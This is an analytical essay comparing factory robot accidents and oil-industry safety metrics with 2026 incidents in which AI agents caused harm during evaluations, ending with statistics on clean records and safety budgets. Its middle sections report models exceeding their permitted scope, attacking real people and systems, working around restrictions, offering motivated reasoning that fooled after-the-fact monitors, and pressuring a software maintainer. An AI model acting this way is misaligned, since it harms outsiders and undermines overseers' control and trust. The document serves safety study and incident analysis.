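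An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to avoid running out of memory. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

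With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

That instruction clearly helped, but with 25 samples, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 30%. No factory would accept a gate interlock that failed that often. The result supports ranking such instructions in the same category as warnings, below barriers.

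Mythos 5 had the information and could state its implications, so under Google DeepMind's scheme its behavior was closer to misalignment than to a mistake, even though AISI had given it the goal. In this respect it was more like the die-cast operator, who knew he should stay out of a running cell, than like the robot.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favors finishing tasks, but they lacked the information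 about that training to confirm it.

The method may be biased, however, because the maintainer really was a person, and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. A model's written reasoning is also hard to verify, and the replays took place in a simulation that a model might have recognized. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study for that reason.

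### Exercises that were supposed to be offline

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to each prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The usual cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests, and none of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack.

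One of the four is also a case of an AI agent deleting data. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It recognized the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. This is fairly close to a robot accident caused by a missing sensor, because supplying the missing information helped.

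Mythos 5 did more damage in another test. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found that stronger hints that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

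An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts after wrongly concluding that it was on a full replica of the internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On July 30 it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. By August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company said it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Someone who classified the incidents in July would probably have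 called them all setup errors.

The setup error is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. It also found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behavior. This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards can also limit stranger failures.

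Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards did much worse. One would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A light curtain doesn't have this weakness because it only detects whether something, such as the robot arm, has broken its beam.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general monitoring caught the problem, though only after the agent had contacted real people. OpenAI's case is the least like a robot accident, because its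 agents got past an existing barrier.

### A false tip about a murder

A case from July 18, 2026 looks much more like an ordinary robot accident. Anthropic had set a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to detectives.

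The false tip was an integration failure under the definition used for robots. Claude had permission to use live websites and was supposed to make up tasks, so it arguably did what Anthropic had asked. No one has reported that it got around a restriction in this case. Letting Claude fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented the tip, as would limiting it to a list of practice pages.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects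 were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the cyberattacks.

Most of the incidents involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. They were ordinary failures in that they did little harm, but the behavior was unlike that of a robot arm, which doesn't look for another way into the next cell when its path is blocked. The amount of harm and the kind of behavior need separate labels, because an incident that does little harm can still involve conduct that would be dangerous in a more capable system with more access.

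### The four answers side by side

| Case | Connected to | Safeguards off or missing | Did as instructed? | Worked around a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the reflector | A sensor that could restart it | Lockout, detection of people | Yes | No |
| Haiku 4.5, police tip | Live websites | A block on submitting forms | Arguably | None reported |
| Opus 4.7, deleted records | The internet, by mistake | Isolation, cyber safeguards | Partly; it attacked the wrong company | None described, but it didn't check for permission |
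| Mythos 5, PyPI package | The internet, by mistake | Isolation, cyber safeguards | It pursued the set goal by harmful means | Yes, on sign-up checks |
| Mythos 5, AISI test | The internet, on purpose | Cyber filters, live monitoring | It pursued the set goal by harmful means | Yes, on network limits |

The middle columns list causes familiar from factory accidents. In each case someone had connected the machine to more than the job required or had left out a protection. People who would prioritize ordinary failures could fairly cite all five cases. The last two columns show how Mythos 5 differed from the robot. Cutting its connection would still have stopped it, as lockout stops a robot arm, but a partial barrier is less dependable against an agent because the agent may search for a gap.

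The agents in the table all worked for organizations that could stop them and read their records. Anthropic describes one case that happened outside testing. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The reviewer in AISI's test also refused an agent's code. Human review kept the code out both times, but it also made the reviewer a target.

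### One fault in many machines

Robots of the same model can share a design fault, but they differ in wear, dirt, local wiring and the people around them, so a valve may leak in one robot and not in another. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they share the same faults. In the incident with the deleted records, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

Different models can share a weakness as well. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

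| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Six of the eight models did this at least occasionally, so the July incident wasn't limited to one model or company. A rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model would never attack. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave up, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, according to their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking was easier.

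Anthropic's newer models scored far better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning was also much more likely to include the suspicion that they were in an alignment test. That possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because its reasoning in 89% of runs included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. It might have acted differently on the real internet.

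Agents can also pass a failure on to other agents, which robot arms in separate cells cannot do. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

It also makes the rate of misbehavior harder to estimate. If Mythos 5's 43 runs had been independent, misbehavior in nine would suggest a true rate between about 11% and 35%. But if some of the nine happened because of what an earlier agent had left online, they aren't nine separate pieces of evidence. Isolating each agent from AISI's own systems couldn't prevent this, because the agents came into contact through a public website. Anthropic found no coordination of this kind in its own four incidents, where each run involved a single copy of Claude.

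### Which incidents anyone would count

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database can include only incidents that somebody has made public. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The tip was in the site's records, marked as spam. If Anthropic had said nothing, the incident would probably never have appeared in any count of AI failures.

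Even the developer can miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

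A longer list of AI incidents may therefore reflect more disclosure or a better search instead of more failures. The classification is also unstable, since Anthropic changed its account of the same three events within six weeks. A collection limited to actual harm could leave out AISI's case because the maintainer stopped the attack in time. Robot injury records also omit near misses.

AI developers could report exposure better than the robot industry has. AISI published both the number of runs and the number that went wrong, while none of the US robot records include both. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are less useful as a denominator because the search deliberately included many in which Claude may have had no internet access.

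Measured rates still depend heavily on the test. In a replication by Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted in seriously harmful ways about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less for the same models in AISI's 100 scenarios. Anthropic's set included a challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope, which may account for some of the difference. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would attack someone in normal use, when their filters are on and few people ask them to break into a network.

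## Whether frequent small accidents predict rare large ones

Small accidents are far more common than large ones, so safety managers have long hoped to use them to predict the large ones. If that worked for every kind of accident, counts of robot injuries or minor AI incidents could help forecast a disaster. Oil and chemical companies are a good test because they have to prevent both minor injuries, such as twisted ankles, and major accidents, such as explosions.

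### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, published the best-known version of the idea in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated from more than 75,000 accident reports that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing no injury. People often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich inferred that companies could reduce major injuries by reducing minor accidents.

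Nobody can check the estimate because Heinrich's files have disappeared. The accident reports he used came from supervisors who generally blamed the worker without investigating further, which may explain why he attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts.

Later figures vary widely. In 1966 Frank Bird analyzed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found ten minor injuries for every serious one. British data from the mid-1990s contain about 13 minor injuries for every major one, and a 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 for every serious injury or death. The Ohio robot claims contain about six milder cases for every one that kept a worker off the job for eight days or more. The figures vary partly because researchers drew the line between minor and serious injuries in different places. But some of the variation is probably real, since a mistake inside a tank of toxic gas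 is less likely to cause only a minor injury.

Even a constant ratio wouldn't prove Heinrich's inference. Suppose a refinery has 200 injuries a year, 190 from slips and hand tools and 10 from leaks. If better boots and gloves prevent half of the slip and tool injuries, the total falls by about 48%. The number of leaks stays the same, so an explosion is just as likely.

The evidence on robots is mixed. In Ohio, serious robot claims fell along with minor ones, as Heinrich would have expected. But in Amazon's robotic warehouses, severe injuries were less common and minor ones more common than in traditional warehouses. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl reported in 2010 that deaths in the oil and gas industry had not fallen for five to eight years, although minor accidents had fallen considerably. They blamed this partly on supervisors who concentrated on common, minor risks and neglected rarer,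 more serious ones.

### Texas City's "best ever" year

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot (52-meter) tower that separated flammable liquids. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in without letting any out. Shortly before the accident, their control system showed the level as about 8 feet when it was 158, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

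Six days earlier, the refinery's manager had told supervisors that its safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". In July 2004 the refinery had reported its lowest ever rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work). BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City, but didn't because injury rates had improved.

Other figures were getting worse. Losses of containment, in which material escapes from pipes or vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions called for by its investigations into process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst and started a fire that did $30 million in damage, but the fire didn't raise the injury rate because nobody was hurt.

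The clearest warning before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery was that liquid in the tower had risen above the instrument's range in more than three quarters of startups over the previous five years. Operators hadn't reported it. The drum system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, only two of which BP had investigated as safety incidents. Frequent small events did foreshadow the explosion, but they were high liquid levels and chemical releases, which a count of cuts and falls doesn't include.

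BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. BP had some of the relevant data but apparently didn't understand or accept the implications, so better measurement alone might not have prevented the disaster.

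Other companies and the regulator, OSHA, made the same mistake. OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board said this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, later told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling and called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend".

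The formula for the injury rate shows why it was such a poor guide:

total recordable incident rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A death counts as one case, so 11 deaths add no more to the rate than 11 cuts that need stitches. Transocean's rate for 2010 was 0.74, down from 0.85 in the first part of 2009. Its bonus formula would have paid executives 115% of their target safety bonus. A board committee cut that to 67.4% because of the deaths, and after a public outcry the executives' safety bonuses went to the victims' families.

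The number of kicks, in which oil or gas enters a well because the first barrier has failed, would have been a better warning. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had dealt with a well control event on March 8, and Transocean crews elsewhere had been slow to detect kicks. BP's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf covered injuries, leaks, fires and oil spills, but not kicks. The spaces for overdue inspections and completed studies of major accident risks were blank.

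Tests of the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency, were misleading too. Every week, crews tested the parts they used in daily drilling, but those tests didn't reveal faults in the emergency systems, including a miswired valve.

Transocean also required everyone on the rig to submit a daily card describing safe or unsafe behavior. Such cards help people notice missing safety glasses but are less useful for hazards inside a well. Some workers hesitated to report colleagues for fear it would get them punished, and meetings focused on how many cards people had submitted. Seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president complained that the company's indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents".

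Both companies' records were worse than the celebrations implied. Transocean had four deaths by October 2009 and was missing all five of its main safety targets. Three people had died at Texas City in 2004. Managers who watched deaths more closely than the overall injury rate would also have had reason to worry.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several other plants that had low injury rates before a serious accident. An explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed seven people in April 2010, a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award. But the list leaves out plants that had equally low rates and no serious accident, so it shows only that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a serious accident.

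### Causes that small and large accidents share

Some conditions lead to both kinds of accident. In September 2004, three workers at the Texas City refinery opened a pipe they thought they had isolated, and hot water and steam burned them, two fatally. According to its manager, the lockout had followed established procedures, but the pipe had no valve for checking whether pressure remained. A robot repairer who can't check for stored energy faces a similar danger. If the pipe had held flammable liquid, the same gap in the procedure could have caused a major fire.

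Fatigue is another shared cause. Some Texas City employees in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). A tired person can fall off a ladder or misread a control screen. Postponed repairs and a fear of reporting mistakes can also contribute to both kinds of accident.

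Other causes of small and large accidents have little in common. Seat belts reduce injuries in vehicles, for example, but don't affect the level of liquid in a tower. A contractor's trailer may stand 121 feet (37 meters) from a process unit for years without anyone being hurt, but all of the Texas City deaths happened in or near such trailers.

At Texas City, the injury rate improved while leaks became more common under the same managers, which is a problem for the view that ordinary and catastrophic failures come from the same organizational weaknesses. Supporters of that view can answer that BP concentrated on making workers follow rules and did little about shared causes, such as postponed repairs. That is plausible, but it means a fall in minor accidents is evidence about major ones only if the company achieved it by fixing a cause of both.

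Robot injury counts are most useful for judging the risk of other physical injuries to people. The same gap in a fence can expose workers to both hand injuries and fatal crushing by a moving arm, so the hand injuries are relevant to the risk of crushing deaths. Strained muscles and falls are much weaker evidence of that risk, and none of these injuries is evidence about an irreversible loss of control over AI.

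### Separate measures for leaks and near misses

In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for measuring process safety in refineries and petrochemical plants. The standard grew out of the Texas City investigation. It sorts measurements into four tiers. Tier 1 covers leaks with the worst consequences, such as a death or a large fire, and Tier 2 covers less serious leaks. Tier 3 covers events in which a safety device, such as a relief valve, has to activate. Tier 4 measures how well a plant maintains its safeguards, for instance by counting overdue inspections.

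Companies can publish the first two tiers and compare them across the industry. The other two are mainly for each plant's own use, but they provide information before anything escapes. An international association of oil and gas producers adopted the same tiers in 2011. BP now has indicators for leaks, fires and overdue inspections, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. These changes are evidence that companies count more of the right events, but they don't show that disasters have become rarer.

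Companies also study incidents that could have killed someone but didn't. Transocean estimated the danger of a dropped object from its mass and the height of its fall, so a heavy wrench that landed on an empty deck still counted. This corrects a weakness in Heinrich's triangle, which puts a near-fatal accident in the same group as a trivial one if neither hurts anyone. A factory using this approach would record a robot arm swinging wildly through an empty cell.

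But Transocean scored the potential severity of incidents by the personal injuries they might have caused. Of the 11 "high potential" incidents BP recorded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2009, only one concerned process safety. Assessing what might have happened is therefore useful only if the people doing it consider the right kind of disaster.

### An AI counterpart

The four tiers could be adapted to AI agents. The examples below are illustrations and come from the incidents of 2026.

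| Tier | What a developer could count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm from an agent acting outside its permitted scope | Mythos 5 getting into a security company's database |
| 2 | Actions outside that scope that do little harm | Opening a website's restricted data without the required token |
| 3 | Forbidden actions that a safeguard stops | A maintainer rejecting an agent's malicious code |
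| 4 | Poorly maintained safeguards | An internet connection left open by mistake |

Others have already proposed parts of such a scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor want compulsory incident reporting, which would cover the first two tiers. Carlucci and colleagues warn about growing lists of exceptions and deleted alerts, both of which a company could count under Tier 4. The Singapore Consensus recommends testing whether AI systems can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. These tests are closer to the "threat measures" that the Norwegian oil company Statoil defined in 2001 to track whether conditions such as weather or ship traffic had become more dangerous than the original risk assessment assumed.

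The categories would need clearer definitions. A refinery can rank leaks partly by the amount of material released, but AI incidents have no comparable unit. The malicious code in the table could belong in Tier 2 because the agent had already sent it to a real person, or in Tier 3 because that person stopped it. Counts also depend on how willing people are to report incidents. According to Texas City's own 2005 safety plan, staff weren't reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

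A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows which minor AI events are precursors of major harm. Large refinery explosions usually require flammable material to escape first, so it makes sense to count leaks. An agent that exceeds its permissions may be an early step toward a loss of control, but someone could develop a pathogen using a model that never exceeds its permissions. A model that was hiding its aims could also stay within its permissions until it had an opportunity to act.

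The oil industry's experience strengthens this objection. Drillers understood why kicks were dangerous, yet BP's figures for the Gulf omitted them. At a 2012 U.S. Chemical Safety Board hearing, one speaker said that no set of indicators could guarantee that a catastrophe wouldn't happen. Another recommended checking indicators against other evidence, such as staff surveys and accident investigations. AI developers could check theirs against red-team tests. If a red team can get a model past its monitors, a low number of blocked actions may mean only that the monitors are missing other actions they should block.

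## How much a record without a catastrophe can prove

Nobody appears to have reported an industrial robot accident that killed ten or more people, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe. A clean record is some evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends mainly on how many chances there were for a disaster and whether the risk was the same each time.

### The rule of three

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of something that has never happened. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a disaster, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

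(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If workers have walked through a gate 3,000 times without an injury, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 each time. The true risk may be much lower, or zero. A clean record only rules out risks so high that the record itself would have been unlikely.

Very short records prove almost nothing. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. If each year since then counts as one trial, four years without an AI catastrophe are consistent with a yearly probability of up to 53%. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) Almost everyone thinks the risk is lower than that, but they must have reasons other than this record. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

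### 56 million robot-years

Industrial robots have a much longer record. IFR (2016) puts the world total at 3,000 in 1973 and gives figures for selected years up to 2015. JARA (2019) continues the series to 2018, and IFR (2023), The Robot Report and IFR (2025) supply totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The total for 2025, 5 million, comes from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Joining these totals with straight lines gives about 56 million robot-years, so the limit for the whole world is:

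3 ÷ 56 million robot-years × 5 million robots = 0.27 accidents a year

That would be about one mass-casualty accident every four years. The same calculation for earlier dates has an odd result:

| End of year | Robots in use | Robot-years so far | Upper limit, accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 454,000 | 2.2 million | 0.63 |
| 2000 | 750,000 | 8.2 million | 0.27 |
| 2010 | 1.1 million | 17.3 million | 0.18 |
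| 2018 | 2.4 million | 29.9 million | 0.24 |
| 2025 | 5.0 million | 56.0 million | 0.27 |

With no disasters on record, the upper limit on the rate of disasters per robot fell nearly sevenfold between 2000 and 2025. The number of robots rose by about the same factor, so the limit on disasters per year across all robots did not fall.

It is fairly safe to assume that no such accident has happened in the United States. Layne's count has no more than nine deaths in any period, so no single accident in it can have killed ten people. The rest of the world is harder to check. China had 43.5% of the world's robots in 2024, according to IFR, and the main accident studies come from countries with far fewer. A disaster in a Chinese factory would probably make the news, but reporters might describe a fire without mentioning that a robot had started it. If we would know about such a disaster in only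 half of the 56 million robot-years, the limit doubles to 0.54 a year.

The exposure figures also depend on the IFR's assumption that most robots last 12 years. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, mentions a pilot study from 2000 that suggested an average life closer to 15 years, but expects some of today's cheap robots to last less than five. A 15-year life would add about half a million robots to the 2025 total, but it would also add to the past robot-years, so the limit would hardly change. Errors in the early figures matter little, because less than 4% of the robot-years came before 1990. With only 40 million robot-years and 4.7 million robots, the limit would be 0.35 a year.

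*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) reports that the IFR data cover more than 90% of the industrial robot market but leave out automated storage systems. The data would therefore not include the machine that killed Robert Williams.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that robots fail independently, since many run the same control software. If a faulty update could make 100,000 robots dangerous on the same day, the number of updates would be a better measure of exposure than the number of robots, and there have been far fewer updates.

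Few engineers would worry about 0.27 mass-casualty accidents a year, because a robot arm bolted to the floor can reach only a few people. That is a better reason for confidence than the statistics, and it would have been just as good in 1975, when there was almost no accident record.

### When the technology changes

The rule of three works only if the risk stays the same, so the count has to start again for a new kind of machine. Suppose factories ran 10,000 humanoid robots for a year without a mass-casualty accident. The upper limit on the risk would be 3 in 10,000 per robot-year, so a fleet of a million could have as many as 300 such accidents a year. The 56 million robot-years recorded for older machines would be relevant only as far as the humanoids resembled them, which engineers would have to judge from the design.

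AI models change faster than robots, so a clean result for one model can be a poor guide to how the next will behave. In the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to attack an outsider, but two of the company's later models sometimes did. Newer models can also be less risky, as Anthropic's seem to be.

Growth in use would weaken the evidence even if the models stayed the same. The upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes next year is three times the ratio of next year's use to all past use. If use doubles every year, next year's use equals all past use, so a record without a catastrophe is consistent with up to three expected catastrophes next year.

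### Six claims out of 1,076

An absence of disasters is most misleading when a few events cause most of the harm, a pattern called heavy-tailed loss. For example, of the 1,076 robot-related compensation claims from Ohio that Suresh and colleagues studied, six (0.6%) were for workers who could never work again. Those six cost about $4.07 million, or 49% of the $8.31 million total. The median claim cost $532, while the average was $7,718.

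A random sample of 100 of these claims would have a 56% chance of missing all six. Without the six, the average cost falls to $3,961, so a sample that looked normal could lead an insurer to set its prices at about half what it needed. Waiting a year or two wouldn't solve the problem either, because at least 14 of the 20 years had no such claim.

Expensive claims can also come from accidents that a company worried only about robots crushing people would overlook. Five falls in the construction industry cost almost $1.3 million, or 15% of the total.

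Cost is an imperfect measure of harm. The one death in the data cost $154,863, less than a quarter of the average for the six disabled workers, probably because compensation for a disabled worker covers years of care and lost wages. The figures also combine claims from different years without adjusting for inflation.

The Ohio claims also do not show how heavy the tail of losses is for AI. All of them are for injuries to individual workers, and two curves that fit them equally well could give very different probabilities of a loss a million times larger. The claims do show why an average from an uneventful period can be far too low, even for familiar machines in a single state.

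### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

People can only study the records of a past that humanity survived, so disasters that kill the people who would have recorded them look rarer than they are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of being hit by some disaster, about 500 would be hit. If people survived on only one in ten of those, 550 planets would still be inhabited, and only 50 of them (9%) would have the disaster in their history. A historian who took 9% as the risk would greatly underestimate it. If the disaster always killed everyone, no surviving historian would find any cases, whether the true risk was 50% or 1%.

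One objection is that survival is evidence of a lower risk. With a 1% risk, 990 of the 1,000 planets would still be inhabited, compared with 500 at a 50% risk. People who count their own existence as evidence could therefore favor the lower risk by about two to one. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is legitimate.

The anthropic shadow doesn't affect the robot record, because a factory accident that killed 50 people would leave witnesses. It also wouldn't hide an AI catastrophe that left people able to record it. To assess extinction risk, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. For example, astronomers can count craters on the Moon to estimate how often asteroids strike, and AI developers can test whether a model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

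### Dividing a safety budget

Developers and governments have to divide their effort between ordinary and catastrophic failures even though the record can't tell them the size of the catastrophic risk. A simple model shows which guesses matter most. Suppose an organization has a budget B, spends x on preventing ordinary failures and spends the rest on preventing catastrophic ones. Without any safety work, the expected yearly loss would be A from ordinary failures and C from catastrophic ones, where C is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. The loss that remains after the work is:

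A·exp(−ax) + C·exp(−b(B − x))

The numbers a and b describe how effective the work is. If a is 1, each unit of effort removes about 63% of whatever ordinary loss is left, so the first unit achieves the most. At the best split, the last bit of effort prevents the same loss on both sides:

aA·exp(−ax) = bC·exp(−b(B − x))

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for x gives:

x = [bB + ln(aA/bC)] / (a + b)

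If the answer is below 0, the whole budget should go to catastrophic failures, and if it is above B, the whole budget should go to ordinary ones.

With a budget of 10 and both kinds of work equally effective (a = b = 1), equal losses give a split of 5 and 5. If the catastrophic loss is 100 times larger, spending on ordinary failures (x) falls only to 2.7, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the losses.

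Spending the whole budget on catastrophic failures would be a mistake in this case. It would leave a total loss slightly above A, because the easy work on ordinary failures would remain undone. An even split leaves 0.68A, and the best split leaves 0.13A. The size of the possible loss can therefore justify giving catastrophic failures the larger share, but not neglecting ordinary ones.

The answer is much more sensitive to b and to the guessed probability. Suppose a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as ordinary failures do in a year, and keep a at 1 and the budget at 10. The table gives the amount that should go to ordinary failures for three yearly probabilities of a catastrophe:

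| Catastrophic loss removed by one unit of effort | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (b = 2) | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 63% (b = 1) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| About 10% (b = 0.1) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% (b = 0.001) | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

In the second row, each tenfold increase in the probability moves 1.15 units, or 11.5% of the budget, to catastrophic failures. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of the probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Two people whose estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, but who agreed about everything else, would disagree about how to spend nearly half of the budget. They couldn't resolve the disagreement by pointing to the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT.

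The share of the budget that goes to preventing catastrophe is largest at intermediate values of b. When this work is very effective, a little money is enough, and the rest can go to ordinary failures. When it is less effective, it needs more money, and at a probability of 1 in 10,000 it can take the whole budget. When it hardly works at all, some of the money goes back to ordinary failures, where it can do some good. Someone who thinks catastrophe research achieves little can therefore reach about the same split as someone who thinks it works well. In the 1-in-10,000 column, for example, b = 1 gives 2.7 and b = 0.001 gives 2.3.

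The model assumes that each unit of effort helps less than the one before, but some safeguards, such as fences, are worthless until they are complete. If work on catastrophe is like that, a small share of the budget might achieve nothing. The model also treats the two kinds of loss as separate, although an ordinary failure could lead to a catastrophe. It covers a single decision, so it leaves out the value of research that would reveal the true values of b and C before the next one. It also treats extinction as a very large loss on the same scale as mistaken refunds, which some people reject on moral grounds.

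### Whether worrying about one risk crowds out the other

Some critics think public attention is like a fixed budget, so attention given to one problem is taken from another. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. If these critics are right, warnings about catastrophe do harm by distracting people from problems such as bias.

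*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

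The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

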